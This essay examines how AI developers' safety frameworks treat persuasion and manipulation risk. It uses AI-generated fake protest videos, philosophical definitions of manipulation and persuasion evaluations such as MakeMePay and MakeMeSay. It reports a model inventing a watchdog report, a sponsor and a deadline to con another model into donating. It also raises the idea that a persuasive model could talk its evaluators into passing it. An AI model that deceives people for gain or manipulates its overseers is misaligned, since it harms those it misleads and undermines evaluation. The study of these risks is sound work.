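# Dangerous persuasion capability in AI models and the classification of AI-generated fake video

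## What AI safety frameworks do and why a risk's category matters

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for testing its most capable AI models and deciding which safeguards they need before release. Most frameworks focus on a few dangers, mainly biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. They have included persuasion, meaning any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, less consistently. OpenAI dropped it from its main framework in 2025, then covered "harmful manipulation" in a later document written to satisfy new laws. Video generators complicate the classification because a realistic clip can mislead people who have never used the model that made it.

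Suppose someone asks an AI model for a video of a street protest, and someone else posts it as news. Which rule, if any, should the developer have applied before releasing the model?

Real cases come close to this. On 8 November 2026, a Facebook account named UK Today posted a clip of a crowd chanting "Deport" in Gosport, a town on England's south coast, under a headline in the style of a news report. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) lists signs that the clip was AI-generated, including a shop sign reading "Teso" beside a larger one reading "Tesco", and a phone that appears in a protester's hand and then vanishes. Two detection tools also indicated that it was AI-generated. Near its end, the post's caption said that the reel did not show actual footage. Protesters had gathered in Gosport two weeks earlier, so a reader who stopped at the headline would have mistaken the footage for real but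 correctly believed that the town had seen a protest.

The account that posted the Gosport clip also disclosed its origin. In other cases, the maker and the spreader are different people. Duke (2025), in *Fact Check*, traced many clips of New York police arresting federal immigration agents to one creator, who had made them with OpenAI's video app Sora. Many of the originals carried a Sora label. Other users copied the clips and spread them across other platforms. Myth Detector's *Circulating Video Collage of Police-Protester Clashes Includes AI-Generated Footage* describes a Facebook user who posted a collage that included Sora scenes of officers pepper-spraying demonstrators and captioned them as real police conduct.

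The companies behind these tools often publish safety frameworks, which are written rules about dangerous models. Full Fact's *Cost of living protest video is AI generated* reports that the picture and sound of another fake British protest video both contained SynthID, an invisible watermark for content made with Google or OpenAI tools.

### From threat model to release decision

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published theirs, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The frameworks were voluntary at first. California's Senate Bill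 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to defining measurable tiers of risk.

Companies' frameworks differ in detail but follow much the same steps. A company begins with a threat model, an account of how someone could use a model's help to cause a catastrophe, including who that someone is and what they lack today. The company then uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the framework requires extra safeguards. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google looks for the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm and sets its "critical capability level" at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave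 injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI then runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, using a version that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. It treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since people with better tools may get more out of the same model later. If the results are unclear, the company can order a "deep dive", which may include outside experts or laboratory studies.

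If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to build safeguards and gather evidence that they work. It can watch for misuse, check who its users are and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It also has to guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone who stole them could remove the other protections.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects with oversight from a board committee. If a model has reached a critical level, Google releases it only after an internal governance body judges the remaining risk acceptable. Outsiders learn about the tests mostly from the system card, a document a company publishes with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards.

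Biological weapons are the clearest example of this sequence, because at each step the people involved know who the attacker is, what the attacker lacks and what a bad test result looks like. The threat model in OpenAI's framework centres on a "novice", someone with a basic technical background in the field who wants to create a known biological threat but lacks the skill. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives that novice meaningful help beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would have given. The general term is uplift, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could do without it. (Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI.) The tests follow five stages of making such a weapon, from the first idea to the release. Specialists write the questions, some of which are about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. If the model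 crosses the threshold, safeguards against misuse must be in place before outsiders get access. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a new agent of the most dangerous class. OpenAI undertakes to halt development at that point until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

Models do reach these thresholds. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unreported flaws and develop attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. The rating required stronger safeguards. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

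### Inside the framework or outside it

When a company includes a risk in its safety framework, it has to look for the dangerous capability before outsiders can use the model, and a bad result can stop the release. The company must be satisfied that the remaining risk is acceptable while it still controls who has access to the model.

This power is weaker than it sounds, partly because the company assesses its own models. Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It also treats a release as adding less risk if a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker protections. OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment, but only if overall risk does not rise meaningfully, the company announces the change, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. The rules also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0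 of Anthropic's framework in February 2026, two more versions in April, another in May and one more after that.

Companies handle risks outside the framework through usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a product. They enforce these policies with filters, monitoring and account bans. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework. It would instead rely on its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, its published rules for how models should behave, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations (coordinated campaigns, usually with a hidden source, to shift opinion or behaviour).

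A company can still test for risks outside its safety framework before launch. Google describes its framework as a complement to other safety practices that address other risks, and a product team may well try to bypass a video model's filters before release. But for risks outside the framework, the company has set no capability level at which it must withhold the model, so any decision to delay rests on ordinary product judgement.

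OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian and European rules, doesn't fit neatly into either arrangement. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI sets out three tiers of ability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, and argues that many manipulation risks are better handled by monitoring after release than by evaluating the model beforehand.

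There is a reasonable case for that view. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes people who typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and who seldom keep to one platform. A test of the model alone would miss most of what makes such a campaign work. But the same finding counts against relying on monitoring, because a developer sees the request and the output on its own service and may lose track of the clip once somebody downloads it. Journalists at Lead Stories checked the Gosport video and published their findings five days after the post went up.

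A request for help growing a dangerous pathogen is suspicious on its face, but harmful requests for protest scenes are harder to filter because a film-maker, a satirist and a hoaxer might all ask for a crowd with flags in the same words. The developer could refuse all such requests, which would make the product much less useful, or allow them and embed a watermark that travels with the file. The watermark leaves the clip just as convincing to a casual viewer, but it gives anyone who checks a good chance of finding out where the clip came from.

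### Chatbots and video generators

Much of the thinking about dangerous persuasion focuses on chatbots. A chatbot can ask what a person believes, tailor an argument to those beliefs, and try another if the person objects. Because the person being influenced is talking to the chatbot, researchers can study the influence fairly easily before release. They can ask volunteers for their views, let them talk to the model, and then ask again.

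A video generator takes a description and returns a file. Everyone who watches the file sees the same thing, and most of them have had no contact with the model. Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026) describes a clip of a large British march in which a man complains that the mainstream media refuses to show the crowd. His complaint works as a fairly shrewd argument, since it explains in advance why no broadcaster has the pictures. But the man in the clip cannot answer a viewer who asks which street this is. The people who post the clip do the rest of the persuading when they write the caption and choose the account and the day.

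The difference affects how the rules apply. Google's threshold for harmful manipulation, which the company calls exploratory, concerns a model that can change beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". Someone who sees the Gosport clip on Facebook has not interacted with a video model. The person who requested the clip has, but the model didn't change that person's mind. The distinction between the two kinds of system can blur, since a propagandist could have a chatbot write fifty captions for fifty audiences and attach the same clip to all of them, though even then the chatbot does the adapting.

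### What a model can do and what people do with it

A model has its capabilities before release, so a company can test for them in advance. How it is used after release depends on people, platforms and events. For biological weapons, a framework can treat capability and use as fairly closely linked, because lack of skill is one of the main obstacles for a would-be attacker, and a model that supplies the skill removes that obstacle.

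The two are much further apart for fake protests. *Video that supposedly shows 'No Kings' protest in the United Kingdom* (Briceño, 2025) examines a clip bearing the watermark of Google's video model Veo, which an X user had presented as a British demonstration against President Trump. The post had drawn more than 154,000 views. *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (Chopra, 2026) reports that the monitoring group NewsGuard found seven AI-generated videos of protests in Iran, with about 3.5 million views in total. Both supporters and opponents of the Iranian government had made them, at a time when internet restrictions had left people short of real footage. That shortage probably helped the clips spread, and no test of a model could have detected it. View counts also don't measure how many viewers believed the clips were real, or whether anyone thought differently about Iran afterwards.

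By September 2026, clips of this kind were appearing in large numbers. Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) cites experts who saw a mass of TikTok videos as an attempt to "amplify societal polarisation". If they are right, the harm may come from the number of clips, and testing whether one clip fools one viewer would not measure it.

The developer in the opening puzzle probably had no framework rule to apply. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its main framework, and the wording of Google's manipulation threshold fits a conversation better than a generated video. The remaining safeguards were usage policies, filters and watermarks. Whether this is a gap or a sensible division of labour depends on how persuasive a model must be before it is dangerous enough to withhold from release. It also depends on whether making a realistic fake video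 uses that persuasive ability, or belongs with disinformation (false or misleading content spread with intent to mislead) or in its own category.

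## Persuasion, manipulation, deception and disinformation

A fake protest video can be both persuasion and disinformation, because persuasion is a way of influencing people and disinformation is a kind of content. Defining each term first makes such a video easier to classify.

Persuasion includes both a doctor's advice and a con artist's pitch. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Manipulators often deceive, but someone who plays on a friend's guilt to borrow money may not tell any lies.

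Misinformation is false or misleading content. It is disinformation if the person spreading it intends to mislead, even if nobody is fooled.

An influence operation is a whole campaign, which may or may not include disinformation. Its organisers could, for example, run a hundred fake accounts that post only accurate news stories, all chosen to make one party look bad. Followers of those accounts would be wrong about who was posting the stories and why.

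### Rational persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, and Google DeepMind's later work on manipulation uses the same division. In both kinds, an AI system produces something likely to convince users to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's independence or the quality of their decision-making. Deception is a special case of manipulation. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because persuasion is influence that a person could at least in theory resist.

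Real conversations often mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames a client about their body. A sound argument is not enough for rational persuasion if the listener can't follow it. On this account, overwhelming someone with technical terms they don't understand is closer to manipulation presented as reasoning.

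The same paper separates two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation itself always does to a person's autonomy, even when the person ends up better off. Outcome harm comes from the belief or action that results from persuasion or manipulation. Rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI system might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might go on to develop an eating disorder.

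For a developer, the attraction of looking at process is practical. Companies' content policies mostly target outcomes, such as a user harming themselves, and outcomes depend heavily on who the user is. Persuading people to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. The developer can't know in advance which of them will turn up, but it can read a transcript and look for threats, flattery or invented expertise. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, turned the distinction into two measurements: propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy, which is how much people change as a result. (European Union rules put more weight on harmful outcomes.)

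El-Sayed and colleagues limit their 2024 paper to text, but parts of it are relevant to video. They list the ability to make realistic, unlabelled synthetic content among the features that help AI systems deceive, and they place deception in the group of techniques most likely to cause harm. They also include cases in which one person uses a model's output, word for word, to persuade someone else. A fake clip that a stranger posts on Facebook therefore fits their analysis more easily than it fits Google's manipulation threshold, which focuses on interactions with the model.

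### What makes influence manipulative

Much of this depends on the idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, which philosophers have found hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that if "bypassing reason" means influence that never engages a person's thinking, as people imagine subliminal advertising to work, then almost nothing counts as manipulation, not even guilt trips. If it means any influence that isn't strictly rational, then dressing smartly for a job interview counts as manipulation.

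Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should go to whatever matters most for the decision. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false beliefs and groundless suspicion. Nagging and peer pressure fit this account less well, since a teenager who gives in to friends and smokes may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle has more recently answered that people who yield to such pressure make a different mistake by acting against their own better judgement.

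Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is unaware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition works well for a website that exploits a bias its users have never noticed. But Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that people also manipulate each other openly. In one of his cases, a worker is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding what he is up to, and she relapses. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can say that a person who sees the pressure and gives way has simply acted on a bad reason, though that seems a strange description of the relapse. Klenk adds that, on the hidden-influence view, a salesman's appeal to a car buyer's pride is no longer manipulation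 if the buyer sees through it, even though the salesman did exactly the same thing.

A more serious objection applies to any account on which manipulation must damage a person's reasoning. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines someone who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. To earn your trust, he first gives you sensible advice, sound arguments and facts you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Your reasoning worked properly throughout, and you had good grounds to trust him. Yet if you later read his diary, you would reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you.

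Even if he was only preparing to manipulate you, the case would be awkward for anyone testing a chatbot, because every message in the transcript would pass inspection. Definitions based on weakened reasoning, including Google DeepMind's, cover most of the cases that worry people but probably miss this one.

Klenk's own definition handles it better. On this view, a manipulator picks a method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method shows the person reasons for doing so. Gorin's plotter used good arguments because they built trust, and would have used bad ones if those had worked as well. Klenk later renamed this carelessness "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "carelessness" suggested laziness and manipulators often plan very carefully.

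It's unclear whether a language model can care or fail to care about anything, so Klenk's definition is easier to apply to the people who build or use one. A company that trained a chatbot to shift opinions and rewarded whatever worked would come close to meeting it, even if most of the chatbot's arguments were true.

### Winning votes with true facts

An undecided voter might ask a chatbot to compare two candidates. The chatbot could persuade the voter to choose one by listing only that candidate's achievements and the other's scandals, even if every statement is accurate. This is plausible because Akbulut and colleagues describe experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

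El-Sayed and colleagues require rational persuasion to use relevant facts. They also list cherry-picking (selectively sharing or omitting information) among the techniques a persuasive model can use to steer a choice. They rate that group of techniques as an intermediate risk of harm, below deception and above tailoring a message to its audience. The chatbot's answer therefore has features of both rational persuasion and manipulation, and the accuracy of each sentence isn't enough to classify it.

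Gorin gives a medical example of manipulating someone without saying anything false. A doctor doesn't want to give a 90-year-old patient the expensive treatment she is demanding. Instead of telling her that 90 percent of patients survive it, he tells her that 10 percent do not. Both figures are true and describe the same risk, but the second frightens her and she refuses the treatment.

The voter's understanding of the chatbot also matters. If the chatbot said it was a campaign tool, the voter could discount its claims, as people discount a barrister's closing speech. If it looked like a neutral guide, the voter would reasonably assume that it had mentioned the important points on both sides. The facts listed could be the same in both cases, and a filter that checked each claim for accuracy would allow both.

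### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether a chatbot could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought evidence couldn't do. The 2,190 American participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed, in their own words, and explained what had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in one sentence, and the participant rated their belief in it from 0 to 100.

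The researchers then assigned participants at random to one of two conversations. In the treatment group, the model argued against the theory. The researchers gave it the participant's reasons and rating and instructed it to "very effectively persuade". In the control group, it discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Both conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. The researchers told all participants that they were talking to an AI.

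In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Belief dropped about 21 percent from its starting level among treated participants, compared with 1 percent in the control group. Afterward, 27.4 percent of treated participants were below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. A second study with slightly different wording found a gap of 12.3 points. When researchers followed up with participants from the first study after ten days and two months, average belief had hardly changed. The effect was weaker, at about 6 points, among people who rated the theory as extremely important to them.

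These gaps, 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, are big. Earlier interventions on related problems had shifted beliefs by about 0.16 standard deviations on average. But the participants were paid survey-takers who had agreed to take part, and Costello and colleagues think it unlikely that many committed believers would choose to argue with a chatbot.

By El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions, this looks much more like rational persuasion than manipulation. The model mostly offered evidence and alternative explanations, and it responded to the reasons each person had given. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. The model did not significantly reduce belief among participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, but there were too few of them to conclude much. The researchers couldn't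 isolate why the conversations worked, because each one mixed arguments with social cues.

A very persuasive model can leave people better informed or worse informed. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared models arguing for conspiracy theories with models arguing against them. They concluded that people are not inherently more resistant to a chatbot that misleads them than to one that informs them. However, debunking produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of a misleading conversation.

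Instructions and safeguards made a large difference. When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2, a recent model, almost entirely refused to promote them. A company that measured only how far its model moved people's ratings could not tell whether the model was spreading conspiracy theories or talking people out of them, since either could produce a high score.

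### False captions, satire and honest mistakes

Protesters gathered in Gosport two weeks before the AI-generated clip of the town appeared. If somebody had filmed them and posted the recording as a riot in a different town, the footage would have been genuine, and a detector for AI-generated video would correctly not have flagged it. The post would still have been disinformation, because the person who wrote the caption would have known it was false.

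Whether the false caption would also be manipulation depends on the definition of manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues wrote theirs for AI output, but applied to a human poster, it probably covers the caption, since their list includes misrepresenting information. The caption doesn't qualify on a stricter reading of "bypassing reason", because a viewer who sees an angry crowd, reads the name of a town and concludes that the crowd gathered there is reasoning normally from a false premise.

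Even on the broader definition, disinformation doesn't have to be manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition requires output that is likely to convince someone. If the poster had captioned an English seaside high street as central Paris, hardly anyone would have believed it, so the post would not have met that definition. It would still have been disinformation, because the poster would have intended to mislead.

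Satire contains false content, but its maker doesn't intend to mislead. A comedian might use a video model to show a prime minister announcing a tax on umbrellas, and label the clip as a joke. The clip is neither deception nor disinformation. It may well be persuasion, if the comedian wants viewers to think less of the prime minister. It works by ridicule more than by argument, but that doesn't make it objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on an audience's emotions in drama may not be wrong, and something similar seems true of comedy.

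The label only protects people who see it. If someone crops it off the umbrella clip and posts it as news, that person is spreading disinformation, even though the comedian was not.

Suppose a viewer believes the cropped copy and forwards it to relatives as a warning. The viewer is spreading misinformation but isn't deceiving anybody. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a distinction between sincerely repeating a misconception, stating a falsehood on purpose and with malicious intent, and saying something false without planning to or meaning any harm. Only the deliberate falsehood is deception. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that invents a court case while trying to answer a legal question has produced misinformation but hasn't lied. Even so, a sincere message may mislead the relatives as much as a hoax would, and the invented case may harm the person relying on it as much as a lie would.

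Klenk points out that people often share fake news to show which group they belong to, with little concern for whether it is true. He considers this closer to manipulation than to deception, because the sharer isn't trying to make anyone believe a falsehood and doesn't much care about giving them reasons. The usual test for disinformation is a poor fit for such people because it requires an intention to mislead, which they may not have.

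This is a practical problem for the developer of a video model. The comedian, the person who crops out the label and the relative who forwards the clip all handle much the same footage, but only the comedian used the model, and the comedian wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

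## Capability as the quality of content a model can produce cheaply

*Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published by OpenAI in December 2023, gave the first detailed definition of dangerous persuasion in a safety framework. OpenAI rated a model by the level of human persuasive content it could match, whether or not its methods were fair. A model that wrote honest op-eds could score as high as one that wrote dishonest ones.

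OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, as in a one-to-one conversation in a grassroots campaign or a highly polished podcast. A model that can match such work can repeat it at almost no cost, along with everything less persuasive. OpenAI therefore defined persuasive capability as "the level of human persuasive content that can be commoditized by the model". To commoditize something is to make it so cheap and plentiful that almost anyone can have it.

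The definition covered "both static and interactive" content, so it applied to both chatbots and fixed items such as articles and generated videos. OpenAI also put tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access) under persuasion.

Persuasion was one of four categories in the framework, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Testers would score a model in each category as Low, Medium, High or Critical, both before and after OpenAI added safeguards. The company could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower in every category with safeguards, and could keep developing it only if it scored High or lower. A High score for persuasion alone after safeguards was therefore enough to stop a release.

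In OpenAI's worked example, a newly trained model scores High for persuasion, so the company holds it back until safeguards bring the score down to Medium. It also tightens security so that foreign disinformation groups can't steal the model. An outside auditor then confirms the result, if the company can find a qualified one.

### What a tester would have to observe

OpenAI gave a reason for each of its four levels, though it called its thresholds above Low "speculative" in every category.

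| Level | What the model's content can match | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already everywhere and have little effect |
| Medium | Typical human work, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | The model is like a big, cheap workforce of moderate skill, useful for biased journalism, election campaigns and scams |
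| High | A "country-wide change agent" | The model could have a dramatic effect on elections |
| Critical | Content that can get almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their natural interest | The model would be a weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

Low and Medium are fairly easy to test. A researcher can show some volunteers the model's article and others a human one, ask everyone's opinion before and after, and compare the changes. Choosing the human article is harder, because the topic affects how much opinions change. An ordinary op-ed about a zoning law may change readers' opinions more than a brilliant one about abortion, since few people have firm views on zoning.

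Medium also covers a wide range, so a model could go from being as persuasive as an average columnist to being clearly more persuasive without changing level. Its definition requires content about as persuasive as typical human work, but in made-up results that OpenAI published to illustrate the scoring, a model rated Medium shifted political beliefs significantly more than the human material did.

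The High level is much harder to test, because a country-wide change agent is presumably a person or a movement, and OpenAI didn't name one. A tester could compare a model's speech with one by a famous campaigner, but the campaigner's influence also came from followers, press coverage and years of reputation, which aren't in the text. To measure the effect directly, the tester would have to release the content across a country and see whether votes changed, which would do the harm the framework was supposed to prevent. Extrapolating from a small study is safer, but the result depends mostly on guesses about how many people would see the content and how long the effect would last.

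A test for the Critical level would have to show that people act, since agreeing with a statement in a survey isn't enough. The sample would have to include very stubborn people, because the threshold is persuading "almost anyone". Someone would also have to decide what each person's natural interest was. Researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers out of their savings. They could use a harmless substitute, such as a small donation, but a person who gives away two dollars may still refuse to give away their savings.

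The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was glad the framework existed but found it vague in several places and thought its Critical thresholds too high. Both complaints apply to persuasion. OpenAI could keep developing a model until it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest, and by then the model might also be able to persuade its evaluators to pass it. OpenAI planned to forecast when its models would reach each level, but that would help only if it could measure progress towards High and Critical.

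### Studies of opinion change

The made-up results also show which tests OpenAI had in mind in 2023. Some would have measured changes in political belief after people read an article or had a long series of conversations with a digital "friend". Others would have measured actions, such as whether people installed a browser extension or typed their password into a fake site after reading the model's email, and whether OpenAI's own employees ran code in which the model had hidden a back door.

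The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports studies of political opinion for a model that could both write and speak. In the text study, OpenAI measured how GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations affected people's opinions on selected political topics, and compared this with the effect of articles by professional writers. The AI material was no more persuasive than the human articles overall, but it was more persuasive in three cases out of twelve. Under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance, this result narrowly placed the text version in the Medium category.

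Three cases out of twelve is weak evidence that the model had an advantage, but Medium only required rough equality with typical human work. A bigger problem is that the researchers compared the chatbot with written articles and not with an ordinary person in conversation, which was OpenAI's other example of Medium.

The voice study did compare the model with human speakers. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in American states with safe Senate seats, presumably to avoid influencing a close race. Participants listened to an audio clip or had a spoken conversation, with either the model or a human as the speaker, and the researchers measured changes in which party they would hypothetically support. The AI clips were 78 percent as effective as the human clips, and the AI conversations were 65 percent as effective as the human ones. A week later, the effect was 0.8 percent for the AI conversations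 and -0.72 percent for the AI clips, so very little remained. OpenAI rated the voice version Low.

Some testers who had looked for weaknesses in GPT-4o worried that false claims would be more persuasive when spoken, especially in an emotional tone. The voice study is only partly reassuring, because the researchers didn't compare the same false claim in speech and in writing.

The text result also made GPT-4o a Medium-risk model overall. OpenAI used the highest category score as the overall rating, and GPT-4o scored Low in the three categories other than persuasion.

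### Ranking against forum users

OpenAI used a different human comparison for its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. People on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. My First Paycheck's *OpenAI Tests AI Persuasion Skills on Reddit's ChangeMyView Forum* explains that OpenAI collected posts from the forum and had its models write persuasive replies in a controlled setting. Human testers then compared the replies with ones by forum users.

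OpenAI reported the results as percentiles, where the 50th meant that a model was about as persuasive as a typical forum user. ChatGPT-3.5, from 2022, reached the 38th percentile. The reasoning model o1-mini reached the 77th in September 2024, and the full o1 model reached the high 80s. OpenAI considered the 95th percentile "clear superhuman performance".

That use of "superhuman" is generous, because the model was compared with people arguing on Reddit in their spare time, and a good barrister might well beat 95 percent of them too. The testers also judged how persuasive a reply seemed, not whether it changed their own minds. The ranking works reasonably well as a test for Medium, since it compares a model with ordinary human writing. But no percentile on it corresponds to High, because even the best forum reply falls far short of changing a country.

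### Two games between models

OpenAI also used two games, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, which it had released in 2023. In both, one AI model tries to influence another, so the tests need no human volunteers.

In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and the other plays a target who has 100 dollars. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) uses a version in which the models talk for up to ten turns, and the game ends early if the target donates or withdraws. The con artist's score is the average amount it receives.

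In MakeMeSay, one model is given a secret codeword and has to get a target model to say it in ordinary conversation. If the codeword is "suede", for example, the first model might bring up shoes. The first model wins only if the target says the word first and then fails to identify it as the codeword when asked.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, had the highest score of any model in the comparison at both games. It obtained a payment in 57 percent of MakeMePay games, according to the AI software company Vellum, and succeeded in 72 percent of MakeMeSay games, according to the software developer Schmalbach.

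OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* still listed the persuasion rating as Medium, the same rating the *o3 mini system card* had listed for a reasoning model a month earlier. The framework allowed the release of models rated Medium or below, so the persuasion ratings did not block GPT-4o, o3-mini or GPT-4.5. It is hard to see what score in either game could have justified High, since even a perfect score in MakeMePay would only show that a model could get money from another model.

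### What the games show about people

People differ in how they respond to evidence, and a single simulated target can't represent them all. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) reran both games with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and varied how the targets updated their beliefs. They instructed some targets to follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, and others to stay close to their starting beliefs or to give new information too much or too little weight.

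One of these rules, which the economist David Grether proposed, shows how much the choice of target can matter. For a question with two possible answers, the rule is:

new odds = (strength of evidence)^β × (starting odds)^α

Here, the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. If β is greater than 1, the target overreacts to evidence. Suppose a target starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20 percent) that a charity is genuine, and a con artist then sends a document of a kind that is four times likelier to exist if the charity is genuine. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are even, or 50 percent. With β at 2, the same document counts as 16 instead of 4, so the odds become 4 to 1 and the probability rises to 80 percent.

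The larger models did well in both games, whether the targets all followed Bayes' rule or used a mixture of rules. Results for individual models varied more. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, posed little risk to targets that followed Bayes' rule but often succeeded against other targets, particularly those that used Grether's rule.

The published transcripts give other reasons for caution. In one round of MakeMePay, OpenAI's openly available model GPT-OSS-120B invented a watchdog's report, a corporate sponsor and a deadline, and the target model agreed to give 20 dollars and then 30. GPT-OSS-120B also invited the target to check the figures on a website. A person could have checked the site or asked a friend, but the target wrote out a calculation of costs and benefits and decided to donate.

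In MakeMeSay, Cheng and colleagues counted a success whenever the target said the codeword, whether or not it noticed what was happening. In the transcript, the target estimated in its written reasoning that the codeword was "suede" with a probability of about 90 percent. It then chose a reply containing the word because it reasoned that saying the codeword would maximise its own payoff. The target had guessed the codeword and said it deliberately, so the result is poor evidence of covert manipulation.

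Dementaviciute and colleagues examined whether different automated tests of persuasion agree. They put fifteen models through nine tests, including both of OpenAI's games, and compared how the tests ranked the models. GPT-4.1-mini was the target wherever a test needed one. The average agreement among the eight most reliable tests was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Seven models came first on at least one test.

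Random noise probably doesn't explain this. When the researchers repeated part of each game, the new rankings were close to the old ones, with correlations of 0.84 for MakeMePay and 0.81 for MakeMeSay. Each game seems to measure something fairly consistently, but not the same thing. Models with more general ability tended to do better at MakeMeSay (a correlation of 0.58), while general ability was almost uncorrelated with performance at MakeMePay (-0.04).

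Refusals account for part of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every game of MakeMePay. In the main results, a refusal scored zero, so a model that declined to run a scam got the same score as one that tried and failed. Leaving refusals out raised the average agreement only to 0.34. Models can also refuse without saying so. Another of the nine tests required models to argue for false claims, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64 percent of its paragraphs. When it argued as instructed, it convinced the target 91 percent of the time, compared with a median of 63 percent across the models.

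OpenAI can partly avoid this problem by testing versions of a model that rarely refuse, and its 2023 framework also called for testing versions trained for the specific misuse. Outside researchers usually have only the released model, so their scores reflect both its ability and its tendency to refuse.

The two reruns also produced different results for GPT-OSS-120B. Cheng and colleagues found it strongly manipulative in both games, but in Dementaviciute and colleagues' rerun it almost always refused to play one of them. The teams set up the games differently, which probably explains why. A regulator who read only one of the papers could badly misjudge the model.

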